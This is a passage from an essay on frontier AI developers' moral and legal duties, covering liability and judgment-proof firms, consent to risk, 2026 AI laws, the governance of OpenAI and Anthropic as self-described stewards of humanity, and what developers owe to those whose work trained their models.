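A developer that cared only about its own money would skip the measure, because it would cost the developer $2 billion and save it only $1 billion. The other $4 billion of expected loss would fall on people who could never recover it. Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay all that it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed this problem with a formal model of accidents.

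The $1 billion figure depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so the measure lowers its expected liability only by as much as it lowers the risk. Under negligence, a company that takes the measure may owe nothing even if the disaster happens anyway. Suppose the measure lowers the chance of disaster from 0.003 to 0.002. By taking it, the developer could avoid 0.003 × $1 trillion = $3 billion in expected liability, and even a selfish developer would pay for it. But victims normally have to prove that the missing measure would have prevented the disaster. If courts can tell when it would have, the saving falls to $1 billion. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that either rule can produce more care from a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes, depending partly on whether care requires money or only effort.

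Insurance would cover little of the gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that one company could get at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. In the example, that would add only $20 million to the expected payout. Trout works for an AI insurer but concludes that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem, because the largest companies could pay $20 billion themselves. He worries more about the race for customers and overconfident founders. He also thinks companies do too little safety research because their rivals share the benefits. His conclusion seems reasonable for disasters of the size he considers, but the disaster in the example is 250 times larger.

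The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested two ways to strengthen the incentive. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which American law imposes strict liability. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it would not give a company more money to pay them. So *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. If a small accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one, a court could make the developer pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. Writing for LawAI, Weil concedes that this works badly for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by a smaller accident.

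### When nobody agrees on the numbers

The example assumes everyone knows that the measure lowers the risk by 0.001. The measure passes Hand's test only if the true reduction is above 0.0004, which is $2 billion divided by $5 trillion. Informed people disagree about the danger from AI by much more than the gap between those two figures, so one engineer may think the measure is plainly required while another thinks it a waste of money.

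*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that courts could use an AI system's own risk assessments as evidence of how likely and how serious a harm was. But if such records make a company easier to sue, it has a reason not to keep them. A court could respond by treating a failure to investigate risks as a breach in itself, since a company that hasn't investigated them cannot know that its product is safe.

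A developer weighing a system's benefits against its harms should also account for uncertainty in both. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against assuming that developers can predict the good their systems will do while accepting their lawyers' claim that nobody could have predicted the harm. A developer that says its next model will probably help cure cancer is already forecasting what that model can do, so it can't refuse to forecast whether the same abilities would help somebody design a virus.

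A developer also can't show that it met its duty of care just by pointing to what its rivals do. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one either, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it might have saved. Similarly, if every frontier developer skipped a cheap and useful test, they could all be negligent.

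Hand's test works worst for the largest disasters. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case, so the expected liability for causing human extinction is zero. A similar problem arises with smaller catastrophes. In Noema, Weil points out that killing a million people would already bankrupt the responsible company, leaving it no financial reason to avoid killing more. None of this reduces what the company morally owes, since its duty is to people who are alive now and whom it can still avoid harming.

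### The lives that delay could cost

Precautions can also lead to deaths. Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a claim that an essay in the British magazine Prospect quotes and criticises. If AI will find treatments for deadly diseases, some people will die during each month of delay whom those treatments would have saved. Hand's test can include these deaths in the burden of a precaution.

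Suppose that AI would lead to a treatment that saves a million lives a year, and that a pause would delay it by six months. The delay would result in 500,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. If the pause also lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by one in a thousand, it would save eight million lives in expectation. The lives saved and lost would be equal if it lowered that chance by one in 16,000. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely than that, or that a pause would do nothing to prevent it, can accept this arithmetic and still agree with Andreessen. But his "any" is too strong, because a delay that prevents a deadly accident also saves lives.

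What the developer delays also matters, since a company can hold back a general-purpose model and still let medical researchers use a narrower one. Delays in drug approval matter too. Amodei says that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he worries that AI will produce more candidate drugs than regulators can handle. If drugs are already waiting for approval, finding more of them six weeks earlier will save few lives. Amodei therefore wants binding safety tests for frontier models and faster approval for the treatments they help to discover.

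The Prospect essay answers Andreessen by saying that an imagined future cannot justify treating living people as expendable. This overlooks that patients who die for lack of a treatment are living people too. A better answer is that injuring people differs from failing to cure them. A doctor may not test a promising drug on strangers without their consent, even if she expects the results to save more people than the test kills. Patients can accept the risk for themselves, but not on behalf of their neighbours.

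### Risk without consent

Hand's test compares total costs with total benefits, regardless of who gets which. A developer could pass it even if its shareholders and customers received most of the benefits and strangers bore most of the risk. Under premise 2 of the argument, this is a moral problem because most of those strangers never agreed to the risk.

Some people do agree to take on the risk, and *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that a user who signs an informed and specific waiver, suited to the size of the risk, may have a weaker claim if something goes wrong. But the waiver covers only that user. If a customer lets an AI agent manage his email and it breaks into a hospital's computer systems, his waiver does not weaken the patients' claims.

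Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be absurd, since nobody could drive to work or light a stove. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people have strong rights against harm, but saw that these rights do not determine how small a chance of harm must be to be permitted. One solution is to let people take risks with others as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. Nozick objected that, for some kinds of harm, this would leave everyone afraid, including people who were never hurt and so never compensated. AI raises a further difficulty, because a developer that can pay Hugging Face for a break-in still cannot compensate anyone for human extinction.

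The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this standard. Each driver endangers the others, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, and licences and speed limits reduce the danger.

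Frontier AI doesn't clearly meet Hansson's rule, which requires a system that puts people at risk to work to their advantage. A farmer without an internet connection faces the same chance of extinction from AI as a shareholder in Anthropic, but so far she has gained much less. If AI leads to a malaria vaccine and she gets it, the exchange becomes fairer, but the rule requires more than a promise that benefits will reach her someday. Even a real benefit wouldn't justify every risk taken to produce it. If slower development would bring the same vaccine a year later with half the danger, she could reasonably prefer to wait.

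On the account that the American legal philosopher John Oberdiek gives in *Imposing Risk* (2017), the farmer has lost something even if the disaster never happens. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Someone who takes another route is unhurt, but he had fewer safe routes to choose from, which limits his freedom to direct his own life. This loss may seem small if he never learns of the trap. But nobody can avoid the risk of human extinction by moving elsewhere, the way someone warned of the trap could avoid the path. If Oberdiek is right, the developers' duty holds even if no disaster happens.

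No company can ask eight billion people for their consent, so the obvious substitute is a public mandate. Legislatures and regulators already permit some dangerous activities, such as flying aircraft over houses, on behalf of people who never individually agreed to them. An elected government has a mandate that a chief executive lacks, though it needs the companies' evidence to know what it is permitting. But American voters can't accept a risk on behalf of people in Nigeria or Brazil, so for dangers that cross borders, a national mandate is better than none but is still far from consent.

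### The law at the end of 2026

Several American states now regulate frontier developers, mostly by requiring them to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic supported, as transparency laws. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and WXXI News reports that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

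These laws help outsiders learn what developers know, but do little to change the incentive in the worked example. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum compared with a safety measure that costs $2 billion. Another Californian law, AB 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

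The European Union's AI Act goes further. Kierans and colleagues explain that it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has high-impact capabilities and so poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act treats a model's abilities as a source of danger whatever use its developer intends. It has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but the National Law Review reports that a law in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation, and in early 2025 the EU abandoned a separate directive it had planned on liability for AI.

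In both America and Europe, much still depends on judges, and there are few rulings to go on. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product-liability claims against a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, discussed in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a New York court let similar claims proceed over the design of an algorithm. Neither ruling found a company negligent, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. Neither case concerned a catastrophe, or strangers who had never used the product, and legal scholars writing in the first half of 2026 still treated the wider question as open.

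Some papers have proposed more definite standards. *Acting with AI* would judge an AI agent's developer by whether the agent's design keeps people involved at foreseeable high-risk steps, since permission given only at the start means little after the agent has been working alone for days. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can have legal force, because an American court may use them to decide what reasonable care requires.

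Scholars also disagree about how much to leave to the courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants lawsuits to play the leading role, while Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think they should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil has a good case when it comes to ordinary accidents, because the threat of damages gives a company a reason to use what it knows about its own product. But somebody has to be able to intervene before a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue it.

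Amodei proposes something of this kind, modelled on US aircraft regulation. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. That would give the public a say, through its government, before a dangerous model went on sale. But the power to block a release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while a developer was still testing its agents.

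## Developers as stewards or trustees for humanity

A developer could take every reasonable precaution, injure nobody and still keep nearly all the benefits of AI for its shareholders. It would have met its duty of care. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more than that, since both say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity. On the stewardship argument, this promise creates a special duty:

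1. A frontier developer controls something on which everyone's future may depend.
2. It has publicly undertaken to manage that thing for everyone's benefit.
3. Anyone who undertakes to manage something for others must put their interests first and answer to them for the results.
4. So the developer must put humanity's interests ahead of its own and answer to humanity.

Because of premise 2, the argument applies most strongly to companies that have made such promises. A company could therefore owe less by promising less, which may seem unfair, but one that promised nothing would still have its duty of care and the duties that come with power.

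### The orchard

A woman goes abroad for two years and asks a neighbour to look after her orchard. He is her steward, and when she comes home she can thank him or tell him to stop.

Years later she dies and leaves the orchard to her brother, in trust for her grandchildren. As trustee, he legally owns the trees but must use them for the grandchildren's benefit. If he sells the crop cheaply to his own cider company, a court can remove him, even if the grandchildren are too young to notice. The brother hires a lawyer, who owns none of the trees but must be loyal to him. Both have fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty owed by anyone entrusted with someone else's interests.

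Four tests help to tell these roles apart:

| | Steward | Trustee | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appointed the agent?** | The owner, though people also call themselves stewards | Whoever set up the trust, or a court | The client |
| **Whose interests count?** | The owner's | The beneficiaries' | The client's |
| **What conflicts are forbidden?** | Whatever the owner rules out | Profiting from the trust without permission | Acting for the other side, or profiting secretly |
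| **Who can remove the agent?** | The owner | A court, and sometimes the beneficiaries | The client, at any time |

Fiduciary duty goes well beyond ordinary honesty. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), the two men shared the lease of a New York hotel, which Salmon managed. When the lease was about to run out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and larger one, and he took it without telling Meinhard. Cardozo, the judge in the Buick case, held that Salmon had to share the new lease because he was managing the business for both of them. A businessman without that duty may usually take an opportunity without telling anyone else.

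### Carnegie, Berle and Dodd

In his 1889 essay *Wealth*, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued that the rich should treat their surplus money as a trust fund and spend it on the community during their lifetimes. He thought a successful man would do more for the poor than they could do for themselves. Carnegie gave away most of his fortune and paid for more than 2,500 libraries.

Carnegie was generous, but he appointed himself trustee and decided what was good for the people he claimed to serve, and they could not dismiss him or hold him to account. In 1892 his company cut wages at its steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and locked out the workers. Several people died when the workers fought hired guards. Some of those workers would surely have preferred better pay to a library.

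In 1931 the American law professor Adolf Berle argued that company managers hold all their powers in trust for the shareholders. He feared that the managers of large companies would enrich themselves because the shareholders were too scattered and weak to stop them. Merrick Dodd, another American law professor, replied in 1932 that a company has a social function as well as a duty to make money, and that its managers could also be trustees for workers, customers and the public.

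Berle answered that nobody should weaken managers' duty to shareholders until there was a clear and enforceable scheme of duties to somebody else, because otherwise managers would answer to no one. In 1954 he conceded that Dodd's view had prevailed, at least for the time being, but his practical worry still applies to AI. A duty to all of humanity gives a developer's managers no guidance, because they can use it to justify any choice. They can say that releasing a model helps patients or that withholding it protects the public, and they can defend high prices as a way to fund safety research or low prices as a way to let more people benefit.

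### OpenAI's promise

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote most of the Charter. The Charter names the beneficiary clearly but is weaker on conflicts of interest. A fiduciary must avoid them or get the beneficiary's informed consent, but OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money, so it promised only to minimise them.

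OpenAI's promise did have some legal force, because the company began in 2015 as a nonprofit charity. The directors of a charity must pursue its purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. OpenAI's directors could also dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was back in five days. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The episode shows that a legal power to remove a chief executive may be worth little when the investors and employees a company depends on oppose its use. But the board had given little explanation, and one that explained its decision better might have succeeded.

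OpenAI then planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the public, arguing that giving up control would violate the fiduciary duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI defended a revised plan, under which the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation and own a large share of it. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now owns 26% of the corporation, Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and employees own 47%.

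The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that OpenAI's foundation formally controls the company, but that in practice the company is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder. Formal control still matters because it gives public officials something to enforce. A later comparison by Not For Private Gain accepts that the attorneys general kept some oversight, but says the nonprofit lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

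OpenAI has also changed how it describes its aims. Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed that in a tax filing released in November 2025, OpenAI no longer referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026) reported concern that the company would now give safety less weight. The removal of "safely" may mean little, since the new wording closely follows the mission statement in the Charter. It is more significant that OpenAI dropped the phrase about financial return, because that phrase was a promise about conflicts of interest.

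Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* points out that the principles OpenAI published in 2026 omit the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity. The principles also omit the promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn either commitment. Latsonas's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* (2026), an essay on OpenAI, opens with a devoted vegan who lectures his friends for years and then orders a steak. Unlike someone changing their own diet, a trustee can't rewrite the terms of the trust because they have become inconvenient.

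Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust. He accused them of abandoning the founding mission and then profiting, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject his claims because he had missed a three-year filing deadline. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. The judge agreed with the jury and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

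The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its promise. It also shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce such a promise in court. A three-year deadline makes sense for a dispute between business partners, but it is poorly suited to a promise to humanity, because the harm from a breach may not appear for decades.

### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The shares closed at $97.17, up from an offer price of $83, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

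Anthropic's prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), defines the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic must weigh this purpose alongside profit and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Anthropic also warned that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

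Balancing interests is less demanding than trusteeship. The brother isn't allowed to weigh the grandchildren's interests against those of his cider company. Anthropic's directors may put humanity first at the shareholders' expense, but the duty to balance doesn't require them to do so every time. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so people harmed by Anthropic's models can't sue on this ground unless they own shares. In a listed company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million is about 20,600 shares.

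Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share, which leaves public investors in the minority. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the company's reason for this arrangement, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". OpenAI's reversal in 2023 showed why protection from investors can be useful, but Anthropic's own claim that its founders are fit to be stewards is poor evidence that they are.

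The trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the board has seven seats:

- The trust elects three directors.
- The other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold most of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

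So the trust can't be sure of winning a vote that splits the board. It also can't dismiss Amodei directly and must work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust protects Anthropic's mission more than an ordinary company's structure would, but it can't reliably remove the company's leaders when their staff support them.

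### May a steward refuse an elected government?

On the day the shares were listed, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." A steward for humanity should resist investors who want it to cut corners. Political pressure is a harder case, because it may come from an elected government.

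Anthropic had already faced such pressure early in 2026. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted it to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. If upheld, the designation would require military contractors such as Amazon and Google to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

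The podcaster Dwarkesh supports Anthropic but thinks the government had good reason not to buy from it. An army can't safely rely on a supplier that may cut it off mid-war, especially when the contract depends on vague terms like "autonomous weapons". He asks readers to imagine Musk reserving the right to withdraw his Starlink satellite service from any war he judged Congress hadn't authorised. Even people who want Congress to authorise wars might not want Musk to decide whether it had. Voters also can't remove Anthropic's founders as they can a government.

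But winning an election doesn't entitle a government to everyone's help with whatever it wants. Dwarkesh argues that the law is weak protection here, because some mass surveillance is already legal and was impractical until now. He estimates that AI could process the footage from all 100 million security cameras in America for about $30 billion a year. If prices keep falling tenfold annually, the same processing would cost $300 million a year two years later.

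It matters a lot whether a developer is refusing to take part or overruling the government. A doctor may refuse to give a lethal injection even where voters support the death penalty, but she may not break into the prison to stop the execution. Anthropic's refusal was like the doctor's, because the government could still buy from someone else. It would have been closer to overruling the government if no other company could have done the work, or if Anthropic had switched Claude off during a military operation. So a developer should state its limits before anyone depends on its product.

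On this view, Anthropic can justify its refusal without being humanity's steward, because any person or company may decline to take part in something it believes to be seriously wrong. If Anthropic claimed to refuse on humanity's behalf, it would have to explain how it knew what humanity wanted, and the US government couldn't claim to speak for humanity either.

The government had a much weaker case for punishing the refusal. Dwarkesh accepts that the department could turn down the contract but objects to its threatening the rest of Anthropic's business. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page by AllMind, which sells AI research tools, reports an August 2026 ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Such a ruling would settle whether the government may punish a company for the limits it sets, but not whether Anthropic chose the right ones.

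### Self-appointed, well paid and hard to dismiss

A developer that declares itself humanity's steward can't later excuse itself by saying that nobody asked it to serve. The lack of an appointment weakens its claim to authority, but it still owes a steward's duties. English law has long taken a similar approach to someone who meddles in a trust without authority. It treats him as a "trustee de son tort", or trustee by his own wrong, who owes the beneficiaries a trustee's duties even though he had no right to take the job.

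Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, seems to accept both halves of this in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He said he felt "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's, and that the rest of the world "deserves" a vote on AI. He urged the public to force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Anthropic could publish its own data voluntarily, but a legal requirement would bind its competitors too.

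Stewards may take payment, but they have a conflict of interest when they can earn more by neglecting their duty. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 246 million shares for each founder. At the first day's closing price, Amodei's holding was worth about $23.8 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and if Amodei gives away 80% of this holding, he will still have almost $4.8 billion. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because a founder who wants to give more to charity also benefits from a higher share price.

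Anthropic would face financial pressure even if its founders gave away everything. thezvi cites reports that it has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. A long pause would leave it paying for computers that brought in no revenue. But it had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it can't plausibly say that a delay of a few months would ruin it.

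A harder problem is that humanity can't give a developer instructions or dismiss it. The grandchildren can't instruct their great-uncle either, but a court can act for them. Attorneys general similarly act for the public when they oversee charities. But the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI represent the people of California and Delaware, and no official represents everyone on earth.

Better information would help a little. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover it. This is a sensible idea, but the public can't respond to what it reads by declining to buy the shares, as investors can. It would need some other way to act on the second prospectus, such as a regulator that could stop the company.

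### Stewards who might not put humans first

Some people in AI think human interests deserve no special priority. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many staff at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people, that view might favour giving them nearly all the world's resources, or even letting them replace humanity. The essay cites estimates by researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

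Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and the essay's evidence about particular companies is even weaker. It lists Anthropic staff who have shared a house with, or married, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. These ties don't show what the staff believe about human extinction, and the essay itself says that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. Its concern is instead that they might accept a higher risk of extinction for the sake of a future with vastly more wellbeing.

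Even so, the objection identifies a real gap in the companies' promises. A director can't tell from "the long-term benefit of humanity" what to do if human interests conflict with those of AI systems. Trusteeship suggests an answer. A vegetarian who becomes trustee of a cattle farm may think the cattle matter as much as the beneficiaries do, but she may not secretly run the farm for the cattle. She has to carry out the trust, get its terms changed openly or resign. Likewise, a developer who has promised to serve humanity may argue that AI systems deserve moral concern, but he may not give them power over people without people's agreement.

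The essay's remedy is for the US government to block the influence of such utilitarians within AI companies. That would punish people for their beliefs and let officials decide which moral theories an engineer may hold. A better remedy would be to restrict what companies may do, whatever their staff believe, for example by forbidding them to give an AI system powers that people couldn't take back.

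### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

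An elected president's signature gives the companies a little of the public recognition they lacked, though it is far from an appointment by humanity. Outside auditors and the embedded evaluators that Amodei has offered to admit could uncover problems that a company would rather hide. But a company's own board committee answers to that board, and the accord doesn't stop founders from profiting or give the public any power to dismiss them. Berle's demand for a clear and enforceable scheme is therefore still unmet. If an auditor finds a model dangerous and the company decides to release it anyway, the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the release.

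## A debt to the people whose work made the systems possible

A developer that had never promised humanity anything would still have built its models out of other people's work. Claude and ChatGPT learned to write from books, articles and web pages, and to program from code that volunteers had put online. Governments paid for much of the early research on neural networks, the kind of program that both of them are. Perhaps developers owe society something simply because they have gained so much from it:

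1. Frontier models depend on a stock of writing, code, science and public investment that the developers did not make.
2. The developers paid for little of that stock.
3. They profit greatly from it.
4. Anyone who profits from what others have made owes them something in return.
5. So frontier developers owe a return to those who made the stock, or to society as their heir.

Premise 4 is too broad. A café gains customers when a theatre opens next door, but it owes the theatre nothing. Defenders of the argument have to explain why a developer's gains are different, and the explanation depends partly on whose work the developer used.

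### Who could claim a return

A novelist has one of the clearer claims. She wrote a book, she earns her living by selling it, and the developer copied it without asking her. She could demand payment for the copying and perhaps a say over future use. Someone who once explained on a forum how to bleed a radiator has a weaker claim, because he wrote to help strangers and lost nothing when a model was trained on his post.

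Open-source licences let anyone use a programmer's code on certain conditions. The popular MIT licence requires users to keep the author's copyright notice with the code. A programmer who chose that licence can't demand a fee, but she can object if a model reproduces her code without the notice.

Publicly funded scientists have already been paid for their work, so they are mostly owed credit. The taxpayers who funded them could ask for a return on the money. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that researchers had deposited in a free public archive over decades. DeepMind later put about 200 million predicted structures online for anyone to use, which looks like a fair return in kind.

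Data workers label examples and rate answers so that models learn what people want. TIME reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text, some of it describing child abuse and torture. These workers can claim that the wage was unfair and that they deserve care for any psychological harm, though not that OpenAI took their work without asking, since they agreed to a wage. OpenAI would owe them fair pay and care even if ChatGPT had made no money.

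Past generations contributed the most and can collect nothing. Nobody can pay Euclid.

### Born in debt

Léon Bourgeois, briefly prime minister of France in the 1890s, argued in *Solidarité* (1896) that everyone owes a debt from birth, because their language, tools and knowledge come from earlier people's efforts. He borrowed from French law the idea of a quasi-contract, which can bind people who never made an agreement. If a man mends his absent neighbour's roof in a storm, she must repay his expenses, even though she never asked him to mend it. Bourgeois thought that people who enjoy the advantages of society similarly owe whatever they would have agreed to as free and equal partners.

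He also argued that people meet their debt to earlier generations through what they do for the living and the unborn, by adding to the inheritance and sharing it with those who have received less. He wanted progressive taxes, free education and insurance against accidents and old age.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, tried to estimate the size of this debt in a 2000 essay for Boston Review. Comparing incomes in rich and poor countries, he concluded that shared resources, above all accumulated knowledge, account for at least 90% of income in the richest societies. He thought this would morally justify a flat income tax of 90%, but suggested 70% in practice, with about half of the proceeds going to everyone as an equal payment. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argued similarly in *Unjust Deserts* (2008) that people today produce far more than their ancestors did mainly because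 they know more, and that nobody now alive can take credit for most of that knowledge.

The percentage is less meaningful than it looks. Suppose that a country's output is its knowledge multiplied by its people's effort:

- A rich country has knowledge of 10 and effort of 1, so it produces 10.
- A poor country has knowledge of 1 and effort of 1, so it produces 1. Comparing the two suggests that knowledge accounts for 90% of the rich country's output.
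- A lazy country has knowledge of 10 and effort of 0.1, so it also produces 1. Comparing it with the rich country suggests that effort accounts for 90%.

Knowledge and effort can't both get credit for 90% of the same income. Simon's comparison shows that people would be much poorer without shared knowledge, but it can't show how much of their income they owe for that knowledge.

Social debt also isn't specific to frontier developers. Dentists and every AI start-up that went bankrupt inherited the same language and science as OpenAI. Bourgeois's argument therefore supports a general duty to pay taxes that rise with what people gain from society. Developers who earned a lot would pay a lot, but for the same reason as everyone else.

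They could also reply that they repay society through better products. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, the public will get far more out of it than the developers do. But the benefits may not go to the people who contributed. An illustrator who loses her commissions gets little from cheap pictures. And a baker who uses stolen flour still owes the miller for it, even if the miller enjoys the bread.

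### Fair play and the neighbourhood loudspeakers

The fair play principle, which H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955, gives a more specific reason for a debt. He argued that when people carry on a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who benefit from their restraint owe them the same restraint. A passenger who dodges her bus fare while everyone else pays treats the others unfairly, even if the bus would have run anyway.

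Nozick objected with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Your neighbours set up a public address system and put each of the 365 adults in the area in charge of it for one day, to play records and tell stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, because people can't give you a benefit you never requested and then demand something in return.

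The American philosopher John Rawls had already limited the principle to people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a just practice. A. John Simmons later explained that accepting a benefit means either trying to get it or taking it willingly and knowingly. Somebody who merely overhears the loudspeakers has received a benefit without accepting it.

But suppose one neighbour runs a cable from the loudspeakers to a recorder, sells the recordings for a lot of money and refuses to take her turn. Nozick's objection doesn't help her, since nobody forced anything on her. Developers are much more like this neighbour than like the listener. They sent programs across the web to copy pages and paid engineers to pick out the most useful ones.

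However, fair play covers only some of the contributors. Wikipedia's editors, open-source programmers and academic mathematicians take part in joint enterprises with rules and burdens. Novelists mostly don't, since each writes and sells her own books. The principle also requires a fair share of the work, not a share of the profits. Wikipedia's editors do their share by checking facts, citing sources and writing articles that others can use, not by paying each other.

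Developers have done some of this. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic both built on it. A company that learns from open research and hides its own does less than its share, unless it has a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping a dangerous method from spreading.

A developer can also damage the practice it draws on. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it. Programmers may well have been getting quicker answers from ChatGPT, but those answers stay in private conversations, where the next programmer can't look them up. A developer that helps to shrink a public source of knowledge has a stronger duty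 to contribute to such sources.

### Borrowing the egg washer

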